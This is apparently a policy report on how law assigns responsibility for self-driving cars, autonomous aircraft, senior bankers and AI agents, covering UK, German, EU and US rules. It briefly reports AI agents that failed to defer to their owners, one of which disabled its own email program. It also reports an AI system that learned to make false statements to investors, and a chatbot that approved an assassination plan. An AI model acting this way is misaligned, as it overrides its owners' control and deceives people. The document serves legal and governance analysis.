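Germany also gives less protection to a person in the driving seat than Britain does. Someone using an approved feature that can signal them to take over may look away from the road, but is still legally the driver. They must take over when the car signals and when they notice, or should notice, that the conditions for using the feature no longer apply. A British user-in-charge has to take over only after a transition demand. A German study suggested that drivers' remaining liability was one reason these cars had not reached the market by 2022. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later sold the feature as an extra for about €6,000, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping it because it cost too much and too few customers wanted it.

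Germany's remote-driving rules, in force since December 2025, take the simpler approach of treating the remote driver as a driver. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Germany* that a driver must put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure the load and wait at the scene of an accident, none of which someone in a control room can do. This is a good argument for creating a new role, as Germany did for the technical supervisor.

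### Pilots who can intervene

The Law Commission divided responsibility differently for aircraft than it had for cars. *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of a Law Commission report published on 20 May, recommends keeping the present definition of a remote pilot. An uncrewed aircraft counts as autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene during the flight. Anyone who oversees an automatic flight and can change its course at any time is a remote pilot, even if they hardly ever do.

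Responsibility for a drone depends mainly on whether somebody has the power to act, while responsibility for a road vehicle depends mainly on whether the vehicle needs somebody to watch it. A woman in a control room who oversees 12 self-flying drones is the pilot of all 12, because she can redirect any of them. If she instead oversaw 12 driverless vans and advised them when they signalled for help, she would not be driving any of them, and the licensed operator would hold the legal role.

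The aviation rule is easier to apply, because it is usually clear whether a person can send the aircraft a command. The Commission also liked that the rule always leaves somebody clearly responsible. But a pilot who is able to prevent an accident may not do so because they are watching another drone at the time. The rule could also give a company an odd incentive to remove the pilot's ability to intervene, since that would remove the pilot's liability. The main protection against this is that the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has to approve autonomous flights.

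On passenger flights, the Commission would give the remote pilot the duties of an airline captain. The pilot would be legally responsible for checking that the aircraft is airworthy and the luggage secure, even if ground staff hundreds of miles away do the checks. The pilot would also have to refuse drunk passengers who might endanger the flight, and make sure everyone gets a safety briefing. The Commission argues that giving one person legal responsibility makes the law clearer and flying safer.

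It is less certain what would excuse a pilot who reasonably trusted the ground staff. The Commission considers the general offence of breaking aviation safety rules unnecessarily complicated and its defences particularly unclear, and recommends reforming it. Prosecutions are rare, but the pilot would take on more duties that depend on other people's work.

Some people the Commission consulted wanted a new role of *flight supervisor* for somebody overseeing many aircraft. The Commission declined for now because it thought a flight supervisor would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot, that the existing role was sufficient and fitted international aviation law, and that nobody yet knew enough about these operations to define a new role.

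### How many aircraft per pilot?

The law is unclear on whether one person may pilot several aircraft at once. If the CAA decides to allow it, the Commission wants the regulations to permit it explicitly, without setting a maximum number of aircraft. The CAA would decide in each case and write any limit into the operator's authorisation.

Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the full report's reasons. More respondents wanted an upper limit than did not, but most of those who wanted one did not want the law to set a number. The Commission agreed that a fixed limit "would risk being arbitrary" and could hold back a new kind of operation. It expects the CAA to publish guidance once it has handled enough applications.

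This is sensible because a fixed limit would suit aircraft no better than vans. One pilot might manage 20 drones inspecting an empty field but struggle with three above a city. But until the guidance appears, each operator may argue for its own limit, and the regulator will have little to compare it with. The CAA could help by publishing the limits it approves and how often pilots had to intervene.

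### When nobody can intervene

If no pilot can intervene, somebody else has to take over the pilot's duties. For drone flights that carry a moderate risk, the present rules tell the operator to allocate certain duties, such as avoiding collisions, to somebody. The Commission thinks this makes little sense, because nobody can steer the aircraft away. It would instead require the operator to use an aircraft that can do the following by itself:

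- keep to the limits and conditions of its authorisation;
- avoid crewed aircraft, and end the flight if continuing would put others at risk;
- obey restrictions on where it may fly;
- follow the operator's procedures;
- keep away from emergency responses unless it has permission.

A duty to act during the flight thus becomes a duty to choose suitable equipment beforehand. The operator can realistically meet this duty but will have to rely heavily on what the manufacturer says about the aircraft.

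Responsibility is harder to divide on passenger flights, because some of the captain's duties do not involve steering. Someone must still check seat belts and report accidents, and the Commission discusses three ways to allocate these duties.

The first option is to give them to the operator, which could delegate the work or let technology do some of it. For example, a sensor could confirm that the luggage is secure. The main advantage is that one party is legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

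Cabin and ground crew could take on the legal duties instead. They are best placed to see a loose seat belt, but dividing the duties among them could leave gaps, and a small aircraft may have no cabin crew.

The last possibility is a flight supervisor, who could not intervene in the flight but would be responsible for checks, briefings and reports. This would put one person in charge of details that each team might otherwise leave to another. But it would be unfair to also hold that person responsible for the flying, which they could not affect.

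The Commission broadly prefers to make the operator legally responsible, though it thinks there is too much uncertainty to recommend this formally. The operator could still appoint a flight supervisor to organise the work, but would keep the legal responsibility itself.

Whichever model is adopted, injured people should not have to prove that anyone was careless. International rules already make airlines strictly liable for passengers' injuries up to a certain amount, and British law makes an aircraft's owner or long-term lessee strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Commission thinks these rules will still work when the aircraft has no pilot.

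Autonomous passenger flights are some way off. The Law Commission doesn't expect approvals for the more advanced uses of AI in aviation for at least a decade. Its *Aviation autonomy* page says its recommendations are now with the government, whose full response is due by May 2027.

### Senior managers in finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

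Certain senior people at a bank, such as the chief executive and the head of risk, need a regulator's approval before they start work. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong with the bank's computers, the regulators can look up whose job it was to manage them.

A regulator can penalise a senior manager for a firm's failure if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
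2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
3. the manager did not take the steps that somebody in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

A manager is therefore not guilty just because something went wrong in their department. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect. The Automated Vehicles Act is stricter because nominated individuals must prove their own diligence, but a senior manager has a much broader responsibility for how a whole part of the business runs.

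The case of TSB, a British bank, is the closest to the problems of automated systems. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers then could not use them properly. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly managed the supplier running the new platform.

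Abarca had not written the software, and another company operated it. The regulator fined him for how he had managed the supplier, which was within his control, but not until five years after the failure.

Regulators have rarely fined senior managers. In the best-known early case, in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, a matter that had little to do with running a business safely. There may be few cases because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done.

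Some evidence suggests that behaviour has changed. When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms in 2020, about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But firms had a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that many banks took the regime seriously but often could not explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business.

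The regime also creates a lot of paperwork. Managers have good reason to record every decision in case they have to defend it later, and some of these records probably protect the manager more than the customer. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to eventually halve the burden, while keeping the principle that senior people answer for their own areas.

### An individual, a company or both?

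The table compares these roles with the British vehicle roles. "Excuse" here means whatever protects the holder from a penalty or a claim.

| Role | Who holds it | What they must be able to do | Excuse | Who pays for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually a company | Keep the vehicle safe and legal | None automatic; the regulator decides whether to act | The vehicle's insurer, which may recover from the company |
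| User-in-charge | Individual | Take over when the car demands it | Immunity for the driving, with exceptions | The vehicle's insurer |
| Licensed operator | Organisation | Detect and respond to problems | Depends on future regulations | The vehicle's insurer |
| German technical supervisor | Individual | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle | No liability without fault | The keeper's insurer |
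| Remote pilot | Individual | Intervene in the flight | Unclear defences | The airline or the aircraft's owner |
| Operator of an autonomous aircraft | Usually a company | Use an aircraft that can fly safely by itself | Not yet settled | The airline or the aircraft's owner |
| Senior manager | Individual, alongside the firm | Manage a part of the business | Reasonable steps | The firm pays customers; managers pay their own fines |

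The case for giving the role to an individual is that a person can feel responsible in a way a company can't. Someone who may lose their career has a strong reason to ask awkward questions and to refuse to go ahead. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and its managers can all say that someone else made the decision. If the role belongs to an individual, the law can also require particular training and a clean record.

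But the argument works much better for Abarca than for a technical supervisor. A senior manager can hire staff, delay a launch or change a supplier. A technical supervisor may have no say over how many vehicles they look after or how long their shift lasts, because the keeper controls the workplace. Penalising a supervisor for missing an alert at the end of a 12-hour shift would do little to shorten later shifts. Germany reduces this unfairness by requiring proof of fault and by insuring the supervisor, but doesn't remove it.

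A company role puts the duty on whoever controls the budget. It also suits a service that runs all night, where several people share the supervision and none of them sees everything. A company is also more likely than an employee to be able to afford repairs and penalties. But the people who made a dangerous decision may suffer no personal consequences, particularly if they have changed jobs by the time the regulator acts.

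Holding both the company and an individual responsible deals with this weakness, provided the individual is senior enough to change things. It costs more to administer and may put good people off the job. Britain's vehicle law does this only in part. Suppose an operator halved its control room staff to save money, and stranded vans began to block ambulances. The regulator could penalise the company for breaking its licensing requirements, but the Act would give it no way to penalise the manager who made the cut unless somebody had also hidden or misreported safety information.

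A rule borrowed from finance would fill that gap. The operator would keep the legal role but would also have to name the senior manager in charge of staffing, who could be penalized unless they had taken reasonable steps. Under such a rule, a manager at Uber might have had to answer for halving the size of its test crews before the Tempe crash.

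## Who is answerable for an AI agent under present law?

Britain has no equivalent of the ASDE or the licensed operator for AI agents. It also has no general AI statute, as the law firm Ashfords notes in *Agentic AI*. The law that applies to an agent depends on what the agent is doing, such as selling goods, handling personal data or giving financial advice. Contract and negligence law cover much of the rest.

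Suppose an online pharmacy in Leeds uses an agent to answer customers and reorder stock. One company trained the underlying model, a second built the agent, and a pharmacy employee approves its larger actions. The agent tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and she ends up in hospital. It also orders 4,000 inhalers instead of 400. The agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the customer and the inhaler supplier would each need to find a person or company to sue instead.

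### The customer in hospital

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is the fullest guide to the customer's claim. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It covers unintended harm. It does not bind judges, but it will probably influence them because very few cases of this kind have reached them.

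The taskforce concluded that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI. The customer would have to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Her claim would be easiest to make against the pharmacy, because it owes her a duty whatever tools it uses. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that professionals are likely to be negligent if they use a new AI system without checking that it suits the task, or fail to oversee its output. They might also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

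Her claim gets weaker further up the supply chain. The company that built the agent may owe her a duty if it should have known that the agent was likely to make harmful errors that pharmacists would struggle to spot. The company that trained the model is unlikely to be liable, because general-purpose models have so many uses that it would be hard to show the company should have foreseen this one. The company that built the agent can therefore be left to pay the compensation itself if its contract with the model developer doesn't let it pass the cost on.

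If a human assistant had carelessly given the same advice, the pharmacy would have had to pay even if its managers had done nothing wrong, because employers are *vicariously liable* for their employees' negligence. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, again because it is not a legal person. The pharmacy may have made the customer's claim harder by replacing the assistant with an agent, since she now has to prove that the pharmacy itself was careless.

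There are two ways around this. First, some organisations owe a *non-delegable duty*, which they can't escape by getting somebody else to do the work. An NHS trust owes one to its patients, so it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an online pharmacy the same way. Second, if an employee carelessly approved the agent's advice, the pharmacy is vicariously liable for that approval. The customer could also sue the employee, but would normally sue the employer, which is more likely to be able to pay.

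Consumer law is simpler. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. This would help somebody whom the pharmacy's agent had misled about prices or refunds.

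### When everybody was careful

The taskforce was fairly confident that injured people could find someone to sue. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

*AI and the Law*, a Law Commission discussion paper from July 2025, gives the example of a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The makers designed the robot to avoid people and tested it thoroughly without anyone being hurt, and nobody can work out why it injured the baby. They would probably struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. Courts ask whether somebody could foresee that kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and a machine that moves around a baby could obviously hurt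 it. But the parents' negligence claim would still fail if the makers took every reasonable precaution, because they would not have been careless.

Unpredictability therefore matters less in civil law than the philosophers' argument about responsibility gaps suggests. The parents lose because negligence requires fault. A robot is a physical product, so they could still claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't require fault. The pharmacy's customer probably couldn't, because a chat agent is pure software, which is unlikely to count as "goods".

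The Law Commission has provisionally proposed to close this gap by treating software and AI systems as products, however they are supplied. It also proposes letting courts presume that a product was defective when proof is exceptionally difficult. It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

Proof is a problem in negligence too. The customer may need to know why the agent gave its advice, and even its developers may be unable to explain that. A court can draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records, which gives companies a good reason to keep them. It can also consider experiments that rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards. But the taskforce accepted that courts might find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the present law.

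The Law Commission thought that whether a liability gap needs filling depends on whether it defeats the purpose of having liability, since people already suffer some harm for which nobody has to pay. The case for filling a gap is strong for physical injury. Parliament has already decided that people injured by a defective kettle need not prove carelessness, and it is hard to see why people injured by defective medical software should have to.

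Criminal law leaves a wider gap, because most crimes require a guilty mind. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors without checking the messages. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest, and starts making them. It is a crime to make such false statements knowingly or recklessly, but the system can't commit a crime and the staff didn't know about them. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew there was a risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably.

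Krook describes a similar problem in the law on encouraging crime. Before Jaswant Singh Chail tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II, he told a chatbot about his plan, and it replied "That's very wise." A person who said this might well have been guilty as an accessory, since even slight encouragement can be enough. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime, and the law does not recognise software as having intentions.

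### The 4,000 inhalers

The supplier wants payment for 4,000 inhalers. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, so the supplier has to show that the agent's order binds the pharmacy. The taskforce left this subject out of its statement, and lawyers disagree about the reasoning.

Pinsent Masons would apply the law of agency, under which an agent's order binds the pharmacy only if the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to place it. Another law firm, Cripps, argues in *Artificial acceptance* that software without a legal identity can't be an agent in the legal sense. Cripps considers it an instrument, so whoever uses it must accept the risk that it behaves unexpectedly.

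The difference could matter if the pharmacy had set a limit of 500 items per order. Under agency law, the pharmacy could refuse to pay if the supplier knew about the limit. If the agent is only an instrument, the limit is more like a setting on the pharmacy's own equipment, and the pharmacy would probably have to rely on the law of mistake. A supplier who knew nothing about the limit would probably be paid on either theory.

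A supplier generally can't enforce an order that it knew was a mistake, but when software trades with software, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at roughly 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the person who wrote the program had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held that the exchange had been wrong to reverse the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but less well for an AI agent, because perhaps nobody wrote a rule about the price it accepted.

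Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* points out that Quoine, the exchange, wanted the court to treat the program as more than a tool, so that the program's own knowledge would count against its user. Air Canada made a similar argument to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and described the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

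Zhai (2026) argues in *Autonomous systems* that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with autonomous systems without special rules. That seems right for most orders, because a business that uses an agent to buy things has chosen to take some risk. Cases where both sides use agents will be harder. According to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, the Law Commission recognised in 2021 that truly autonomous systems make it less clear whose intention to make a contract counts.

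### Should the agent answer for itself?

Parliament could make AI agents legal persons, so that people could sue them directly. The Law Commission discussed this option without recommending it. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, and legal systems have given versions of it to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Making AI systems open to lawsuits might fill some liability gaps, and a system with something to lose might learn to avoid causing harm.

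An AI agent with legal personhood would need money to pay claims, and its developer could use it to avoid liability. The Law Commission also thought it unclear whether any present system was advanced enough for personhood. The need for money seems a decisive objection for now. That money would have to come from the developer, the deployer or an insurer, and the law can require them to pay without creating a new legal person, as Britain does with insurers of self-driving cars. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny AI personhood.

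### Three roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than British law to assigning roles in advance. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so someone who uses an agent to book their holiday has no deployer duties.

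Most of the important duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that writes code or reorders stock is usually not high-risk.

| Role | Main duties for a high-risk system | What can happen if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Manage the risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
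| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign suitable people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The same fines |
| Person assigned to oversight | Carry out the tasks the deployer gives them | Whatever national employment and liability law allows |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article gives overseers immunity. A recruiter who wrongly approves an agent's decision to reject an applicant has no protection comparable to a user-in-charge's under British law.

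An overseer may also lack the information they need. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a meeting of thirty experts. One agent may combine a model, tools and smaller agents from several companies, and the Act's roles do not fit such a chain neatly. The overseer may see only the final answer when the mistake happened several steps earlier, and another company may control the logs.

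Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a small firm that sets up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants has probably become a provider, and would then have to document and test a system it didn't build.

The original developer then stops being the provider of that system. It must normally give the firm information and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a developer whose customers ignore its warnings, but a sentence in the developer's terms can also leave a small firm with the heaviest duties and no right to the documents it needs to meet them.

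None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

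### Who pays in the EU?

The AI Act does not settle who compensates an injured person, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce noted in a consultation reported in the Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that question for some kinds of harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

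If the pharmacy's customer lived in Dublin and the agent reached the market after that date, she could claim against the company that built it without proving carelessness, but she would have to show that the agent was defective and caused her injury. She could also claim against the maker of a defective component, and the model might count as a component. A court could order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refused. It could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that a defect was likely.

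The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It wouldn't help the pharmacy with its inhalers or an applicant whom a recruitment agent wrongly rejected.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these other claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases where the claimant must prove fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected applicant must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country, and on existing rules about discrimination and data protection.

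### California and Congress

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else.

An example from Mukherjee and Chang shows why such a rule might be attractive. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and couldn't supervise every step, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses. The agents' independence therefore protects both the user and the developer, the only parties who could be sued.

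AB 316 would probably not settle this case, because copyright is a matter of federal law. Even in an ordinary Californian negligence claim, a defendant could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, instead of arguing that it acted autonomously. Courts will have to distinguish these two similar arguments. AB 316 is still useful because it prevents a company from using autonomy alone as an excuse.

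A further-reaching proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That liability would fall on the company that trained the model, which is the company English negligence law is least likely to reach. But as of early December 2026 the Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

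### What the contracts say

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, divide responsibility clearly among those involved, and decide in advance which actions need human approval. Farrag and Saber (2026) note in *Where Accountability Lives* that human accountability is one of the framework's four pillars, and that the framework adapts human approval to counter automation bias. Companies could use the framework as a checklist when they negotiate contracts.

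Many users never negotiate the terms on which they use an AI tool. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) studied fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights to the code and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences, however much of the work the tool had done by itself. Making users responsible makes sense when a programmer reads a line of code that the tool suggested, but it is harder to defend when an agent rewrites half a program overnight.

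Farrag and Saber compared terms like these with the tools' documentation. The terms for Cursor, a popular coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it. Yet Cursor's documentation describes a feature that evaluates changes itself and approves those below a risk level that a human has set, which leaves the user responsible for a check that the software carried out.

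A user who checked carefully might struggle to prove it. Farrag and Saber looked in the documentation for four coding tools and found nothing that would record whether the user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether they approved the change. The study covers published documents, so it can't show how carefully programmers review code.

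Contracts of this kind determine which company bears the cost, but they don't generally take away an outsider's rights. If code written by an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the patient could still sue the tool's provider for negligence, whatever the software firm had agreed to. The firm might then have to reimburse the provider if the contract required it.

### Who holds which duty?

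For the pharmacy in Leeds, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Duty | Who holds it |
| --- | --- |
| Treat consumers fairly | The pharmacy |
| Pay for what the agent orders | The pharmacy, in most cases |
| Choose, test and oversee the agent with reasonable care | The pharmacy |
| Build the agent with reasonable care | Probably the company that built it; only rarely the model's developer |
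| Compensate an injured customer when everyone was careful | Nobody, unless the pharmacy owes a non-delegable duty |
| Keep the agent safe as its model changes | Nobody in particular, unless a contract assigns it |
| Tell a regulator about dangerous behaviour | Nobody in general, though rules for particular sectors may require it |
| Respond within a set time when the agent gets into trouble | Nobody, unless a contract assigns it |

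Most of the clear duties belong to the business that deploys the agent. That is convenient for customers, who know which business they dealt with. But a deployer such as the pharmacy can't retrain the model, and may not know when the developer has changed it. Its best protection is a contract that requires the other companies involved to warn it about changes, share their logs and contribute to compensation. A large hospital group might negotiate such a contract, but a small pharmacy will probably have to accept the other companies' standard terms.

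The employee who approves the agent's actions has no special legal role. No British statute sets a minimum time for each decision or excuses an employee who couldn't reasonably have spotted the mistake.

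## Could the British roles be given to developers, deployers and overseers of AI agents?

If the roles in the Automated Vehicles Act applied to AI agents, they would divide responsibility differently from present law.

Suppose a software firm builds a purchasing agent on a laboratory's general-purpose model and sells the agent to a chain of garden centres. The chain tells the agent to keep its shelves full as cheaply as possible, and an employee at head office oversees it. The agent finds a bulk discount and orders 400 tubs of swimming-pool chlorine for a branch that can store 50. The delivery driver leaves the rest in the yard, rain gets into the tubs, and the fumes put a neighbour in hospital.

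The software firm had given the agent no way to check storage space, and the chain had never told it how much the branch could hold. Under present law, the neighbour would probably sue the chain and would have to prove that it had been careless.

The Act doesn't cover purchasing agents, so we have to infer each party's responsibilities under the British roles from how the Act treats cars. Those responsibilities would depend on the employee's job.

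### When the employee approves every order

If the agent proposes each order and waits for the employee to click "approve", she is in much the same position as a driver using driver assistance. A car that needs a person to watch it fails the self-driving test, and an agent that needs a person to check every order would presumably fail an equivalent test. No company would then have to answer to a regulator for the agent's orders, and the employee would have no immunity.

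If she carelessly approved the 400 tubs, the chain would have to compensate the neighbour, as it would today. The software firm would owe whatever its contract and the law of negligence already require. So the British roles would change almost nothing in the arrangement where the overseer most needs help. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an employee with 200 orders to review may do no better.

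She does face less legal risk than a driver, who can be prosecuted personally for careless driving. A careless purchase usually isn't a crime, and her employer normally pays for it, so she is more likely to lose her job than to end up in court.

### When the agent calls for help

If the agent places routine orders by itself and calls the employee when it reaches the limits of what it may do, she resembles a user-in-charge, who can do other things until called.

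A regulator would first have to approve the agent for particular conditions, such as orders under £2,000 for non-hazardous goods from existing suppliers. The duties would then be divided roughly as follows.

| Party | What it would owe |
| --- | --- |
| Software firm, as the authorised company | Answer to the regulator for orders the agent places alone; keep the agent up to standard when its model or tools change |
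| Employee | Respond to a valid call within the time allowed; answer for what she then decides |
| Garden-centre chain | Give the agent accurate information, such as storage limits; install updates; have somebody suitable available to take calls; hold insurance |
| Laboratory | Nothing directly to the regulator; give the software firm whatever their contract requires |

The agent ordered the chlorine without calling anyone, so the employee would not be to blame, even if a glance at her screen would have shown the order. The regulator would ask the software firm why its agent had bought hazardous goods outside its approved limits, and could require a fix for every customer. If Parliament also copied the insurance rules for self-driving cars, the chain's insurer would pay the neighbour and then try to recover the money from the software firm. Today the software firm generally has to explain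 itself only if somebody sues it or its contract requires it.

A missed call would matter less than it does in a car. If the employee doesn't respond, the agent can drop the order, which usually hurts no one, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane is still dangerous. The law would therefore have less reason to penalise her for missing the call, except where dropping the order could be dangerous, as when a hospital is running out of oxygen.

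It is harder to make sure that the agent calls when it should. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers. The agents could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

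Those agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer models may judge this better. But a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the model's judgement. Ordinary software outside the model could force a call whenever an order includes hazardous goods or is far larger than usual, and either rule would have forced one for the chlorine order.

### When many agents run unattended

Suppose instead that the chain has 60 branches, each with its own agent. Nobody reviews individual orders, but three people at head office respond to alerts. This is closest to a fleet of driverless vans under a licensed operator. The chain could hold the licence itself or pay a specialist firm to be the operator, as a single shop would probably have to.

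The operator's job of detecting and responding to problems may be more valuable for AI agents than for cars. A car's mistake can cause a crash within seconds, but the chlorine order might take three days to arrive, which would give an alert operator time to cancel it. The Act's division of duties suggests the following answers.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
| --- | --- |
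| The agent had the branch's storage limit but ignored it | The software firm |
| Nobody gave the agent the storage limit | The operator; also the software firm if the agent should have refused to order without it |
| An alert about the order went unread for three days | The operator |
| The agent sent no alert | The software firm; also the operator if its own checks should have caught the order |
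| The laboratory changed the model, and the agent began to over-order | The software firm, which might have a claim against the laboratory |

The three people at head office would have no legal role of their own, like the control-room staff for a driverless van. The main change from today is that the operator would have to respond to problems within a reasonable time, and a regulator could penalise it for leaving alerts unread before anyone was hurt.

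A duty to detect problems could also correct a bad incentive. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that careful monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against a company, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. An operator with this duty couldn't claim ignorance, because failing to look would itself be a breach.

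### Classifying agents by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides agents into five levels according to the user's part in the work. The garden-centre examples are this report's own.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | At the garden centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Directs the work; the agent acts only on request or with approval | The employee approves every order |
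| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | The employee and the agent divide up the orders |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which brands to favour |
| 4. Approver | Resolves problems the agent can't, and signs off important actions | The agent calls about hazardous goods |
| 5. Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | The agents run unattended |

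The names are easy to misread. A person who approves every order is a level 1 "operator", while a level 4 "approver" is told only about exceptions. A licensed operator would have more duties than a level 5 observer, because it would have to cancel bad orders and fix problems as well as be able to switch the agents off.

Feng and colleagues don't say who should be liable at each level. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer could sell the same agent with or without an approval step. They propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may work. To find an agent's level, testers could run it without human help, then add help until it succeeded. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels and calls for stricter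 controls at the higher ones.

The chain would learn from a certificate how much the agent will involve its staff, but not whether the agent orders sensibly. Authorisation under the Act covers both whether a car needs watching and whether it drives well enough, so a certificate could replace only part of authorisation.

### Proposals that borrow from vehicle law

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses the Automated Vehicles Act as its model. The brief builds on *Levels of Autonomy*, a workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues. It sets out its own five levels of autonomy and moves liability from the user to the developers as the agent becomes more autonomous.

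Interface counts the laboratory and the software firm together as developers and would often make them jointly responsible, so the neighbour would not have to find out which of them made the mistake. It would also copy the rule that an insurer pays first.

Interface's brief is inconsistent about where liability moves. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but a later passage leaves users "in charge" up to and including level 3. This inconsistency suggests that levels would be as hard to separate for agents as they were for cars. The brief also describes the Act as relying on levels of autonomy, but the Act has a single threshold.

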